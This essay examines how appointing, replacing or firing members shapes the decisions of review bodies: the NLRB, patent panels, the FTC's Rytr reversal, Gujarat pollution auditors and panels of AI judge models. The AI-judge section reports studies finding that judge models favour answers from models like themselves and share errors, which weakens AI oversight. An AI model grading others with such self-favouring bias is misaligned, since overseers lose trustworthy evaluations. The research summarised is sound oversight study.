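In *A New NLRB Majority*, the law firm Taft tells employers to expect the board to restore the General Motors test and calls a return to MV Transportation likely. These forecasts are more specific than most forecasts about courts because they include the rule the new majority will adopt as well as the side that will benefit. Taft can be this specific because an earlier majority from the same party has already written the opinions adopting these rules.

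The timing of a reversal is harder to predict than its direction. Biden's appointees decided Endurance after more than three years in the majority, only days before they lost it. By tradition, the board overrules a precedent only if three members vote to, so two Republicans held back even when they outnumbered the one Democrat. Taft expected the reversals to take 12 to 24 months once Republicans had the votes.

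A majority on the National Labor Relations Board can overturn a precedent even if neither side asks it to. It did so in July 2019, when it overturned a precedent on how employers may stop recognising a union. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Repeatedly Topples Precedent Without Public Input* (2019) counted at least ten occasions during Trump's first term when the board settled the law without giving notice or inviting public comment.

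Counting reversals is less informative than it sounds. The Washington Free Beacon's *Obama NLRB Wiped Out 4,500 Years of Legal Precedent* reported a claim by three lawyers from a firm that represents employers that Obama's board had overturned 91 precedents without a Republican vote. The lawyers got the 4,500 years by adding up the ages of the overturned rulings and rules. By that method, discarding one minor ruling from 1940 counts for more than discarding five important ones from 2005.

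The figure of 91 reversals is more useful, although it comes from critics of the board and there is no comparable count for Republican majorities. It averages about 11 reversals a year. If the board decided roughly 260 contested cases a year at the time, as it did in 2024, about one decision in 24 overturned a precedent. Most of the board's decisions therefore apply existing rules to particular employers.

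Membership also matters in those cases. Panels of three members usually decide them, and in unfair labor practice cases the chance of a pro-labor result rises with each Democrat on the panel. Adding one Democrat to an otherwise Republican panel makes more difference than adding one Republican to an otherwise Democratic panel. Cohen and Kastellec found the reverse on the appeals courts, where a lone Republican appointee had more influence than a lone Democratic one, so an appointer cannot assume that lone members have the same effect on every body.

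The same voting records show no direct effect of the president, Congress or the appeals courts on these decisions, whereas Moe had found that all three mattered. All three may have influenced the decisions partly through the choice of members. The decision of the administrative law judge who first heard the case remained a strong predictor of the panel's ruling, so a forecaster needs to know that decision as well as the panel's party make-up.

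### Seats for the other party

A president could pack a commission even while following a rule that reserves seats for the other party. For example, a conservative president who has filled his party's three seats might look for two conservative Democrats to fill the others.

Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel's *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018) tested whether presidents fill seats reserved for the other party with people who share the president's views. They collected several hundred appointments to agencies with party-balance rules and estimated the appointees' views from their political donations. Earlier presidents could often find sympathetic members of the other party. In recent decades, however, appointees from the other party have usually held views typical of their own party and far from the president's.

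Feinstein and Hemel connect the change to the sorting of the parties, which has left few conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans to appoint. The Senate matters too, because its leaders from the party opposing the president often propose names for these seats and can slow other nominations if the president ignores them.

These rules affect who joins a commission more than they affect who wins. Suppose a president's three appointees stand at 70, 80 and 90 on a scale from liberal to conservative, and two members from the other party stand at 10 and 20. The median member is at 70, so the president's side controls the result. If he could fill the other two seats with conservatives at 75 and 85, the median would move to 80. The rules keep the deciding vote with the most moderate of his appointees and ensure that someone can publish a dissent.

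If the seats at 10 and 20 in the example are empty, the three remaining members stand at 70, 80 and 90, and the median is again 80. Leaving the seats vacant therefore moves the deciding vote as far as filling them with allies. The FTC's rule has this weakness because it limits the number of members from one party but does not require any from another.

Both parties have left seats meant for the other party empty. Biden's White House left one of the two Republican seats on the National Labor Relations Board vacant for more than a year, though those seats are reserved by tradition rather than by law. The Federal Trade Commission has had only Republican commissioners since the spring of 2025.

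### Patent judges added for a rehearing

The US patent office provides the most direct example of an appointer adding members to a body to change a particular ruling. Its Patent Trial and Appeal Board has many judges but normally decides cases in panels of three. The law lets the office's director choose each panel's members, and for years the office sometimes enlarged a panel after it had ruled and had the larger panel decide the same question again.

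In Nidec v. Zhongshan, the Chinese motor manufacturer Broad Ocean had asked the board to cancel a patent belonging to its competitor Nidec. The board agreed to consider one of its arguments but declined to consider another because Broad Ocean had failed to supply a required statement about a translation. Broad Ocean corrected the mistake in a second petition. By then it had missed the one-year deadline that applies once a patent owner has sued, so it asked to join the new petition to its own earlier case.

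The panel refused by two votes to one. The majority thought the law allowed new parties to join a case, but did not allow an existing party to add arguments after the deadline. Broad Ocean asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. The board's acting chief judge, on behalf of the director, added two judges, who both sided with the original dissenter, and Broad Ocean won by three votes to two.

The patent office had enlarged panels before. In Target v. Destination Maternity, which raised the same question about joining cases, it expanded the panel from five members to seven. In Alappat, an older dispute over a patent application for an oscilloscope display, the five members it added included the head of the office and two of his senior officials.

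| Case | First ruling | Members added | Second ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alappat, 1991–1992 | 3–0 for the applicant | 5 | 5–3 against the applicant |
| Target, 2014–2015 | 3–2 against joining the cases | 2 | 4–3 for joining them |
| Nidec, 2015 | 2–1 against joining the cases | 2 | 3–2 for joining them |

None of the original members changed sides in any of the three cases, and every added member voted for the office's preferred result. The dispute and the parties stayed the same within each case, so neither case selection nor a change in the political climate can explain the reversals. The Supreme Court's 1871 reversal on paper money was similar in this respect, but the patent office was in a stronger position than President Grant. It could choose the new members after learning exactly how the old ones had voted, and pick them from a large staff of judges whose views on the question might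 already be published.

This near-certainty does not carry over to ordinary appointments. The office enlarged only panels whose rulings it disliked, and presumably only when it expected to win. Randomly chosen judges might well have split.

Nidec appealed to the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals. In 2017 a panel of three appeals judges upheld the cancellation based on the argument Broad Ocean had raised in time, so it didn't have to rule on the enlargement. But two of the judges, Timothy Dyk and Evan Wallach, criticised the enlargement in a separate opinion. The office said it enlarged panels to keep the board's decisions uniform, but Dyk and Wallach doubted that adding judges after an unwelcome ruling was a proper way to do that.

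In 2015, at the appeal hearing in Yissum v. Sony, a lawyer for the patent office agreed with a judge that the office had rearranged panels to get the result it wanted. He said the director was making sure panels followed her policy.

The office's victories were predictable but less durable. In Alappat (1994), the Federal Circuit accepted that the head of the office could form such a panel but overturned the panel's ruling on the merits. In Facebook v. Windy City (2020), the court held that a party may not use a late petition to add issues to its own case, which was essentially the view of the judges the office had outvoted in Target and Nidec.

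In 2018 the office announced that it would no longer favor enlarging panels and set up a special panel for important questions. By default its members were the director, the commissioner for patents and the board's chief judge. In 2021, in United States v. Arthrex, the Supreme Court held that the director must be able to review the board's final decisions in these cases personally. The office replaced the special panel with review by the director in 2023.

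A director who dislikes a ruling can now replace it without extra votes. In October 2025 the director also took over the board judges' job of deciding whether to open a review. A lawyer trying to predict what will happen to a contested patent may now learn more from the director's policy than from the names of the judges.

### Removal at will

The FTC's majority last changed through dismissals. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Democratic chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks after Trump took office, as is customary, leaving two Republicans and two Democrats. Trump could have gained a majority by filling her seat with the Senate's consent, but in March 2025 he fired the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya.

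The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump did not accuse either commissioner of these, but told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that the dismissals left only two commissioners, both Republicans. The commission later withdrew an order it had approved under its Democratic majority against an AI writing service.

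Slaughter sued, relying on Humphrey's Executor, a unanimous 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld the same protection after Franklin Roosevelt fired a commissioner. A trial judge ordered her reinstatement in July 2025, and an appeals court refused to suspend the order. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes, the Supreme Court then suspended it while the case continued, so Trump had most of the benefit of the dismissals long before their legality was settled.

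On 29 June 2026 the court ruled six to three for Trump. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power by making rules, judging cases within the agency and suing in federal court, and that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise that power. The court overruled whatever remained of Humphrey's Executor. All three Trump appointees joined the majority, and the three justices appointed by Democrats dissented.

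The ruling affects many agencies besides the FTC. CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that more than two dozen have similar protections. But the court did not decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal, and it treated the Federal Reserve as a possible exception.

The court confirmed that exception in a companion case, Trump v. Cook. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors by five to four. Kavanaugh wrote separately in support of the result and Barrett dissented. In the tariff case four months earlier, Barrett had voted against the president and Kavanaugh for him, so neither justice's vote in one dispute over presidential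 power reliably predicted their vote in the next.

### Forecasting when members can be fired

Most evidence about commissions comes from a time when presidents had to wait for terms to end or members to resign. A president who can fire members at will can end a hostile majority on his first day, whereas the president in the earlier example had a 40 percent chance of waiting more than a year for a hostile seat to open.

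A president who fires board members can quickly stop rulings he dislikes, but he may not get the ones he wants. In January 2025 the NLRB had two Democrats, one Republican and two empty seats. Trump could have gained a Republican majority by filling the empty seats. Instead he fired one of the Democrats, Gwynne Wilcox, which left the board with two members when it needs three to decide cases.

The Senate did not restore the quorum until December. The law firm McNees counted 86 decisions in contested cases in 2025, 67 percent fewer than in 2024, and called the year a "lost year" for changes that employers wanted. The precedents set by Biden's appointees stayed in force throughout. Someone who predicted in January that the board would soon turn towards employers would have been right about the direction but at least a year early.

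The power to fire also makes a member's own views less important. Suppose a commissioner has an 80 percent chance of voting as the president wishes. If the president learns of her vote in advance and can replace her once with someone equally reliable, his chance of getting the vote he wants rises to 96 percent. She may also change her vote to keep her job. So a forecaster should pay less attention to her record and more to what the president wants on the day of the vote.

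The power to fire commissioners should therefore reduce the drift that has disappointed presidents in their Supreme Court appointees, but it also makes the results less durable. The next president can fire them just as quickly, and members who would once have stayed on will no longer be there to delay the reversal.

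## Experiments in which reviewers were assigned or exchanged

A court that assigns judges to cases by lot doesn't change their pay, their terms or who appoints them. In a controlled experiment, a researcher decides who reviews each case and can also change the reviewers' working conditions. If the researcher picks at random which cases get the new arrangement, politics and differences between the cases can't explain a large gap in the results. No government is likely to allow this with its supreme court, but researchers have done it with pollution auditors in India and with AI models that grade the work of other AI models.

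### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the readings to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Ordinarily the plant chooses and pays the firm that reviews it. Auditors and people at the plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings they reported.

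Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator from 2009. It covered all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. At 233 plants, chosen at random, they changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
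- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more than the others.

The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of these plants, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

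In the ordinary system, the auditor's finding was easy to predict. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers'. Auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention.

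Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher for auditors in the ordinary system than for the engineers. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued at the treated plants, where 39 percent of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers'.

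Pollution at the treated plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. But the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases in which a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases in which a reading was just above the limit. The 0.21 estimate depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11, though they thought the extreme readings were genuine.

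Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a treated plant than at one that had hired it directly, so the result cannot come from better auditors replacing worse ones. A plant in the ordinary system could have switched firms, but the new firm would have had the same reason to please it. The result fits the strategic account of judging, in which reviewers respond to whoever can reward or punish them.

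The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-measurement and accuracy bonuses, because each treated plant received all four. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. A plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings. The bonuses are a partial exception because they began a year later. Reported pollution at treated plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, but the researchers had not randomised the timing, so something else could have contributed.

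For human boards that decide contested questions, the evidence about hiring and pay is more useful than the evidence about checking. Board members who need their next contract from the organisation they review have much the same incentive as Gujarat's auditors, as would an auditor hired by the AI developer it inspects. But checking an auditor's work depends on a second team being able to measure the dust from a chimney again. No such measurement can settle whether an abortion ban violates a constitution, so a bonus for agreeing with a second panel would only reward members for predicting that panel's decision.

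### How AI models review and vote

Researchers and companies now often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to grade the output of other models. They give the judge model a question, an answer and written instructions, and a program extracts the verdict from the judge's text. The judge may score the answer alone, compare it with a reference answer, or choose the better of two answers.

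The order of two answers can affect which one a judge picks, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of models, each from the same developer and series, and found that judges named a different winner in 55 percent of comparisons after the order changed. The researchers counted each reversal as a tie.

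In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed replacing a single large model as judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model scored answers separately. The researchers combined the scores by majority vote when answers were marked right or wrong, and by averaging when they were rated from one to five.

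On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than one-seventh of the cost. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, and GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. The panel had a much smaller advantage over its best member, Haiku, which scored 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87 alone. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions, since its score on the first set rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when the researchers told it not to overthink.

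The voting rule affects what an appointer can gain by adding a member. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested committees that accept a piece of database code only if every judge accepts it. Adding a judge to such a committee can lower the number of acceptances but never raise it, so an appointer who wants more rejections can predict the direction of any change without knowing anything about the new judge. Under majority rule, the appointer would need to know how the new judge is likely to vote.

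### Three judges that make the same mistakes

Suppose three judges each decide the same 100 cases and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, at least two judges will be wrong in about 10 cases, so a majority vote gets about 90 right. Suppose instead that all three get the same 18 difficult cases wrong, and that each makes two other mistakes that the others do not. The majority is then wrong in those 18 cases and right in 82, two more than a single judge.

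Replacing one of these judges changes little. If the newcomer also gets 80 cases right but its errors are unrelated to the others', the two remaining judges still outvote it in the 18 difficult cases. The panel's errors rise slightly, to about 19, because the newcomer occasionally shares one of the remaining judges' separate mistakes. If a second newcomer with unrelated errors replaces another old member, the total falls to about 10.

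A formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. Let k be the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same cases. The panel is then worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. In the original panel of the example, ρ is 0.875, so three judges are worth about 1.1 votes.

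Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.2 votes.

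The nine-model panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as its best member's 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that nine judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Removing a member raised the panel's accuracy in six of the nine possible cases, by as much as 1.3 percentage points.

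Other tests found the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges, models that anyone can download and run, amounted to 3.5 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product labels, and estimated that they amounted to only 2.6. Yet that panel outperformed every individual judge, whereas Kohli's did not beat its best member by any meaningful margin.

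Choosing models from different companies only partly reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models in the same family and 0.34 for models in different families. Kohli found a much smaller gap, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Judges can also share weaknesses that ordinary accuracy tests miss. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added misleading cues to cases, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer. Cues that changed one recent model's verdict also changed another's 30 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for cues that did not change the first model's verdict.

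People seemed more independent in Kohli's data. Ten human labellers would have been worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the test. But each person's answer in this estimate was drawn at random from everyone's answers to the same item, so the estimate could not capture whether particular people tend to think alike. A board whose members share an appointer, a profession or a legal philosophy may have fewer effective votes than ten strangers. On a contested question, there may also be no agreed answer against which to measure errors. The arithmetic of replacing members still applies, because two members who always vote together will outvote any third.

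### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models favour models that resemble them in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They gave 39 models thousands of questions in both multiple-choice and free-form versions. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its answers and mistakes matched those of nine judge models. The judges then marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

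Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of answers from a smaller Qwen model correct but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51 percent on the multiple-choice questions and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent. This is probably because a judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, so better judges will not necessarily be more independent.

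Awuni and colleagues compared the marks that different judges gave to the same model family, because a judge's higher marks for its own family may reflect better answers. Judges from four families compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which produced 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own answers.

All four families did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better when the judge came from their own family. The simpler comparison would have put the bias at 16 points for Qwen, the strongest family, and almost zero for Yi, the weakest. Changing the panel from an even balance of the four families altered 18.5 percent of outcomes. Judges tended to favour text they found more predictable. This preference statistically accounted for much of the family effect, but the experiment could not show that it was the cause.

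These models were at least a year or two old, and newer ones do not all show the same bias. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured systems from their own providers more than human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, and GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its own developer, OpenAI. A judge's developer is therefore a weak predictor of which systems it will favour.

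Human reviewers can also favour people like themselves, and Goel and colleagues cite evidence of this among job interviewers. The comparison is most relevant to boards that judge the work of their members' own profession or former employer, and less relevant to disputes over values, where members may recognise an argument's style and still reject its conclusion.

### The same cases with a different judge

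The most direct way to test a membership change is to give the same cases to a different judge. Han and Kim took 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on and had five models judge which answer in each pair was better. The answers came from nine systems, which allow 36 possible pairings, and the users' votes showed a clear winner in 23 of them. The table compares the judges' conclusions with the users'.

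| Judge | Pairings ranked differently from human voters, out of 36 | Clear conclusions that matched the voters' | Same verdict in three repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 | 94% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 | 100% |

Replacing Haiku with Flash-Lite would have changed hardly any conclusions about which system was better, but replacing either with Luna would have changed many. A model's size did not predict how closely it matched the voters, since Anthropic's smallest model matched them more closely than its two larger ones. The smallest model may not have judged better, however, because the voters may have preferred worse answers. The last column matters too, because some verdicts that change after an exchange would also have changed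 if the same judge had run again. Han and Kim planned to include a sixth judge but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

Other tests found much smaller differences. *Magis-Bench* (2026) found that four judges ranked models almost identically on magistrate-level legal tasks, ordering only about 4 percent of model pairs differently on average. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) also found close agreement on one set of chatbot tasks, but on a harder set, switching between Gemini and Claude Sonnet judges changed the order of 18 to 29 percent of pairs. Incomplete answers may have affected those figures.

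Replacing a reviewer can change many pass-or-fail rulings even when the ranking stays similar. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model checked 9,874 items in AI agents' research work. They agreed on 93 percent of the verdicts and ranked the agents similarly. But in 648 of their 715 disagreements, Qwen passed the item and DeepSeek failed it. Replacing DeepSeek with Qwen would have raised the pass rate from 82 to 88 percent and reversed more than a third of DeepSeek's failures.

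Disagreement can be greater on questions of safety. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared four judges and found that pairs of them agreed on 63 to 88 percent of verdicts. If one of these models were the only reviewer, replacing it with another would therefore change 12 to 37 percent of the verdicts, depending on the pair.

A panel should reduce the effect of replacing any one judge. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) replaced the only judge on 378 submissions, and the outcome changed in 7.9 percent of them. Dropping one judge from a panel of four changed 3.8 percent of outcomes. These figures do not show how much of the difference came from using a panel, because dropping one judge of four is a smaller change than replacing the only judge. A fairer test would replace one of the four with a fifth model, but the study did not include that test.

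Each model in these panels votes without seeing the others' votes, and its verdict does not affect whether it stays on the panel. The experiments therefore leave out persuasion, reluctance to dissent and fear of removal, all of which can affect human boards. The panels most closely resemble a board whose members vote separately and have secure terms.

An appointer choosing a model can also test every candidate on old cases first. Testing DeepSeek and Qwen on a sample of the *ARE-bench* items would probably have shown that Qwen was more lenient. Appointers of human members can rarely run such a test. For models, the results are a good guide only while new cases resemble the old ones and the model and its instructions stay the same, so the appointer has to test again if the developer updates the model.

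## Who appoints the bodies that review AI systems

People who appoint human reviewers can seldom test candidates on old cases, but Donald Trump had something close to such a test at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when he returned to the presidency in January 2025. Two of its members had recently explained in writing why they would have dropped a case against Rytr, an AI writing service. Trump made one of them chair, and eleven months later the commission cancelled its order against Rytr, largely for the reasons the two had given.

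### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a subscription to more than 40 writing tools, for text such as emails, job descriptions and song lyrics. One tool drafted customer reviews. A user entered a product name or a few keywords and chose a tone, and the tool produced up to three versions. Subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of breaking the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. According to the law firm Reed Smith, this was one of five AI cases that the commission announced as Operation AI Comply. The commission said that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, and that the generated reviews contained specific details the users had never supplied, but it did not allege that anyone had posted one of these reviews.

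The FTC charged that Rytr had given its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive other people. It also charged that offering the tool was unfair, because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. Rytr settled and agreed not to sell any service dedicated to writing reviews. The FTC approved the final order on 16 December 2024 by three votes to two.

The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had each published a dissent when the commission announced the case. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) disputed the deception charge. He argued that a supplier breaks the law if its product is inherently deceptive or has no real use except deception, if it passes on false marketing material, or if it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to deceive. He thought Rytr had done none of these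 things. He wrote that the majority's theory would also make lawbreakers of companies that make pencils and printers, because someone could use their products to write a false review. He added that the commission was moving into AI regulation too early and that its theory threatened free speech.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) disputes the unfairness charge against Rytr. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Holyoak saw no evidence of injury, since the commission could not identify any draft that had been posted, and she thought the majority had ignored the benefits. For example, someone reviewing a dog shampoo might not think to mention shedding until they saw it in an AI draft. She also thought that banning the whole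 service went too far, even if Rytr had broken the law.

### The new commissioners' decision

None of the three commissioners who approved the order was still in office a year later. The chair had resigned, and Trump had fired the other two Democrats. Holyoak had also left. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that by December 2025 only two of the five seats were filled, by Ferguson and Mark Meador, a Republican who had joined that year. According to the FTC, they voted 2–0 on 22 December to set the Rytr order aside.

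The FTC can reopen an old order if the facts or the law have changed, or if the public interest requires it. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Meador relied on the public interest alone, without claiming that Rytr's product or the governing law had changed since 2024. They held that the original complaint had never described a violation, and that the order therefore protected nobody and unduly burdened AI innovation.

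The new decision took much of its reasoning from the dissents. It quoted Ferguson's list of pencils and printers and his warning about "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle". It also adopted Holyoak's points about missing evidence of injury and neglected benefits, but it did not repeat Ferguson's free speech argument.

Rytr agreed to the cancellation of the old order and waived its right to a formal notice and 30 days to respond, so nobody defended the order. A company that has settled will usually welcome release from its promises, so a new majority can undo a settlement more easily than a ruling that someone fought for and won.

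### Whether the dissents foretold the result

In December 2024, anyone who had read the dissents could have guessed the direction of a future ruling, because Trump had already named Ferguson as the next chair and a Republican majority was likely to follow. The dissents were better evidence than a general record of someone's views because they concerned the exact question the new majority would face. President Grant had similar evidence in 1870, when he nominated a judge who had already upheld paper money.

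Two orders about oil companies help to separate the effect of the dissents from that of White House policy on AI. In January 2025, days before the inauguration, the FTC's outgoing majority approved settlements that kept two oil executives off company boards, John Hess at Chevron and Scott Sheffield at Exxon. The commission had accused both men of supporting oil producers' efforts to manage the market. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented in both cases. Later in 2025 the commission set aside both orders by three votes to none, again holding that the complaints had not described a violation.

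A published dissent and a new majority were apparently enough to produce the oil decisions, although the administration may have had its own reasons to ease restrictions on oil companies. AI policy cannot explain these decisions.

Unlike the Rytr case, the FTC's case against DoNotPay had Ferguson's support. The commission announced both cases on the same day, and accused DoNotPay of misleading customers about what its AI service could do. When Ferguson and Meador cancelled the Rytr order, they cited DoNotPay as the kind of enforcement that would continue. A forecaster could have predicted both outcomes from Ferguson's reasons, but would have been wrong about DoNotPay if they had expected the new majority to abandon every AI case.

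These comparisons favour the dissents as a guide to which orders will be reversed, but they cover only known reversals. Commissioners published about a hundred dissenting statements between 2019 and early 2025, so a dissent alone does not show that an order is likely to be reversed. A fair test would list every order that Ferguson and Holyoak opposed and count how many survived.

#### What the White House added

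The dissents did not indicate when the commission would act. In March 2025, Chevron, Hess and Sheffield had petitioned for a change in the oil cases. The commission took up the Rytr case without such a petition, which Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) describes as uncommon. It did so because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, had told it to review all its final orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". According to Inside Privacy, the Rytr decision was the first FTC action to carry out the plan. Rytr had stopped offering the review tool before the 2024 complaint, so without the plan the commission might have left the order alone.

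Ferguson and Meador also used White House policy in their legal reasoning, writing that the order conflicted with the plan and with an executive order on AI that Trump had signed in January 2025. Neither document existed when the two Republicans wrote their dissents. A forecaster using only the dissents would therefore have predicted the result and most of the reasons, but missed the conflict with White House policy, which a later president could change by issuing a different plan.

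It is harder to say whether pressure affected the votes. Ferguson had taken his position before Trump returned to office, so he did not adopt it in response to the plan. Meador had not voted on Rytr before, and he joined the FTC soon after Trump fired the two Democrats. Conviction, party loyalty or caution could explain his vote.

The dismissals may have changed the outcome of the Rytr case but not of the oil cases. If the two fired Democrats had still been in office in December 2025, and had voted as they did in 2024, the vote on Rytr would have been two to two and the order would have stood. In the oil cases, Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador would have outvoted them three to two. But the administration could have avoided a tie over Rytr by filling Holyoak's seat before the vote.

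The result could last even after the commission's majority changes. A future Democratic commission that wanted to restore the ban would probably have to bring a new case, and Rytr, having been released from the ban, would have little reason to settle on the same terms.

### How other bodies choose their members

The Rytr case allows this kind of test because the FTC publishes its votes and its members sign their dissents. Other bodies that review AI disclose much less about who decided what. The table compares the FTC with two expert panels, the board that reviews Meta's decisions about online posts, and a trust that helps govern the AI developer Anthropic.

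| Body | Who chooses the members | Term | Ties to industry | Force of its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | The president, with the Senate's consent | Seven years | No other job while in office | Binding, unless a court overturns them |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Two years, renewable | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Advisory |
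| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Three years | Some members come from the private sector | Advisory |
| Meta's Oversight Board | The board selects and its trustees appoint | Three years, up to three times | Meta pays for it through a trust | Binding on single posts, advisory on policy |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | One year | No financial stake in Anthropic | Elects company directors |

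FTC commissioners have the longest terms in the table but little job security, because the president may now remove them at will (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026).

### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems sold or used there, provides for a panel of independent experts. Its members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. They can also send the office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a serious risk. The Commission announced the first 60 members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*.

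*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the EU's scientific panel on AI. The European Commission chooses the members after a public call for applications. If qualified people apply, it must choose at least one and at most three from each EU country, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, so the Commission would have to amend the regulation to appoint more.

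The Commission may dismiss an expert who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality. Disagreeing with the AI Office is not a ground for dismissal. If a seat falls vacant, the Commission normally fills it from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria in the original call but were not appointed. This makes it harder to bring in a loyalist partway through a term.

All 60 appointments last two years, so when they end in 2028 the Commission can replace as many members as it likes without dismissing anyone. The regulation allows renewals but sets no criteria for granting them. A member who wants a second term therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with the Commission.

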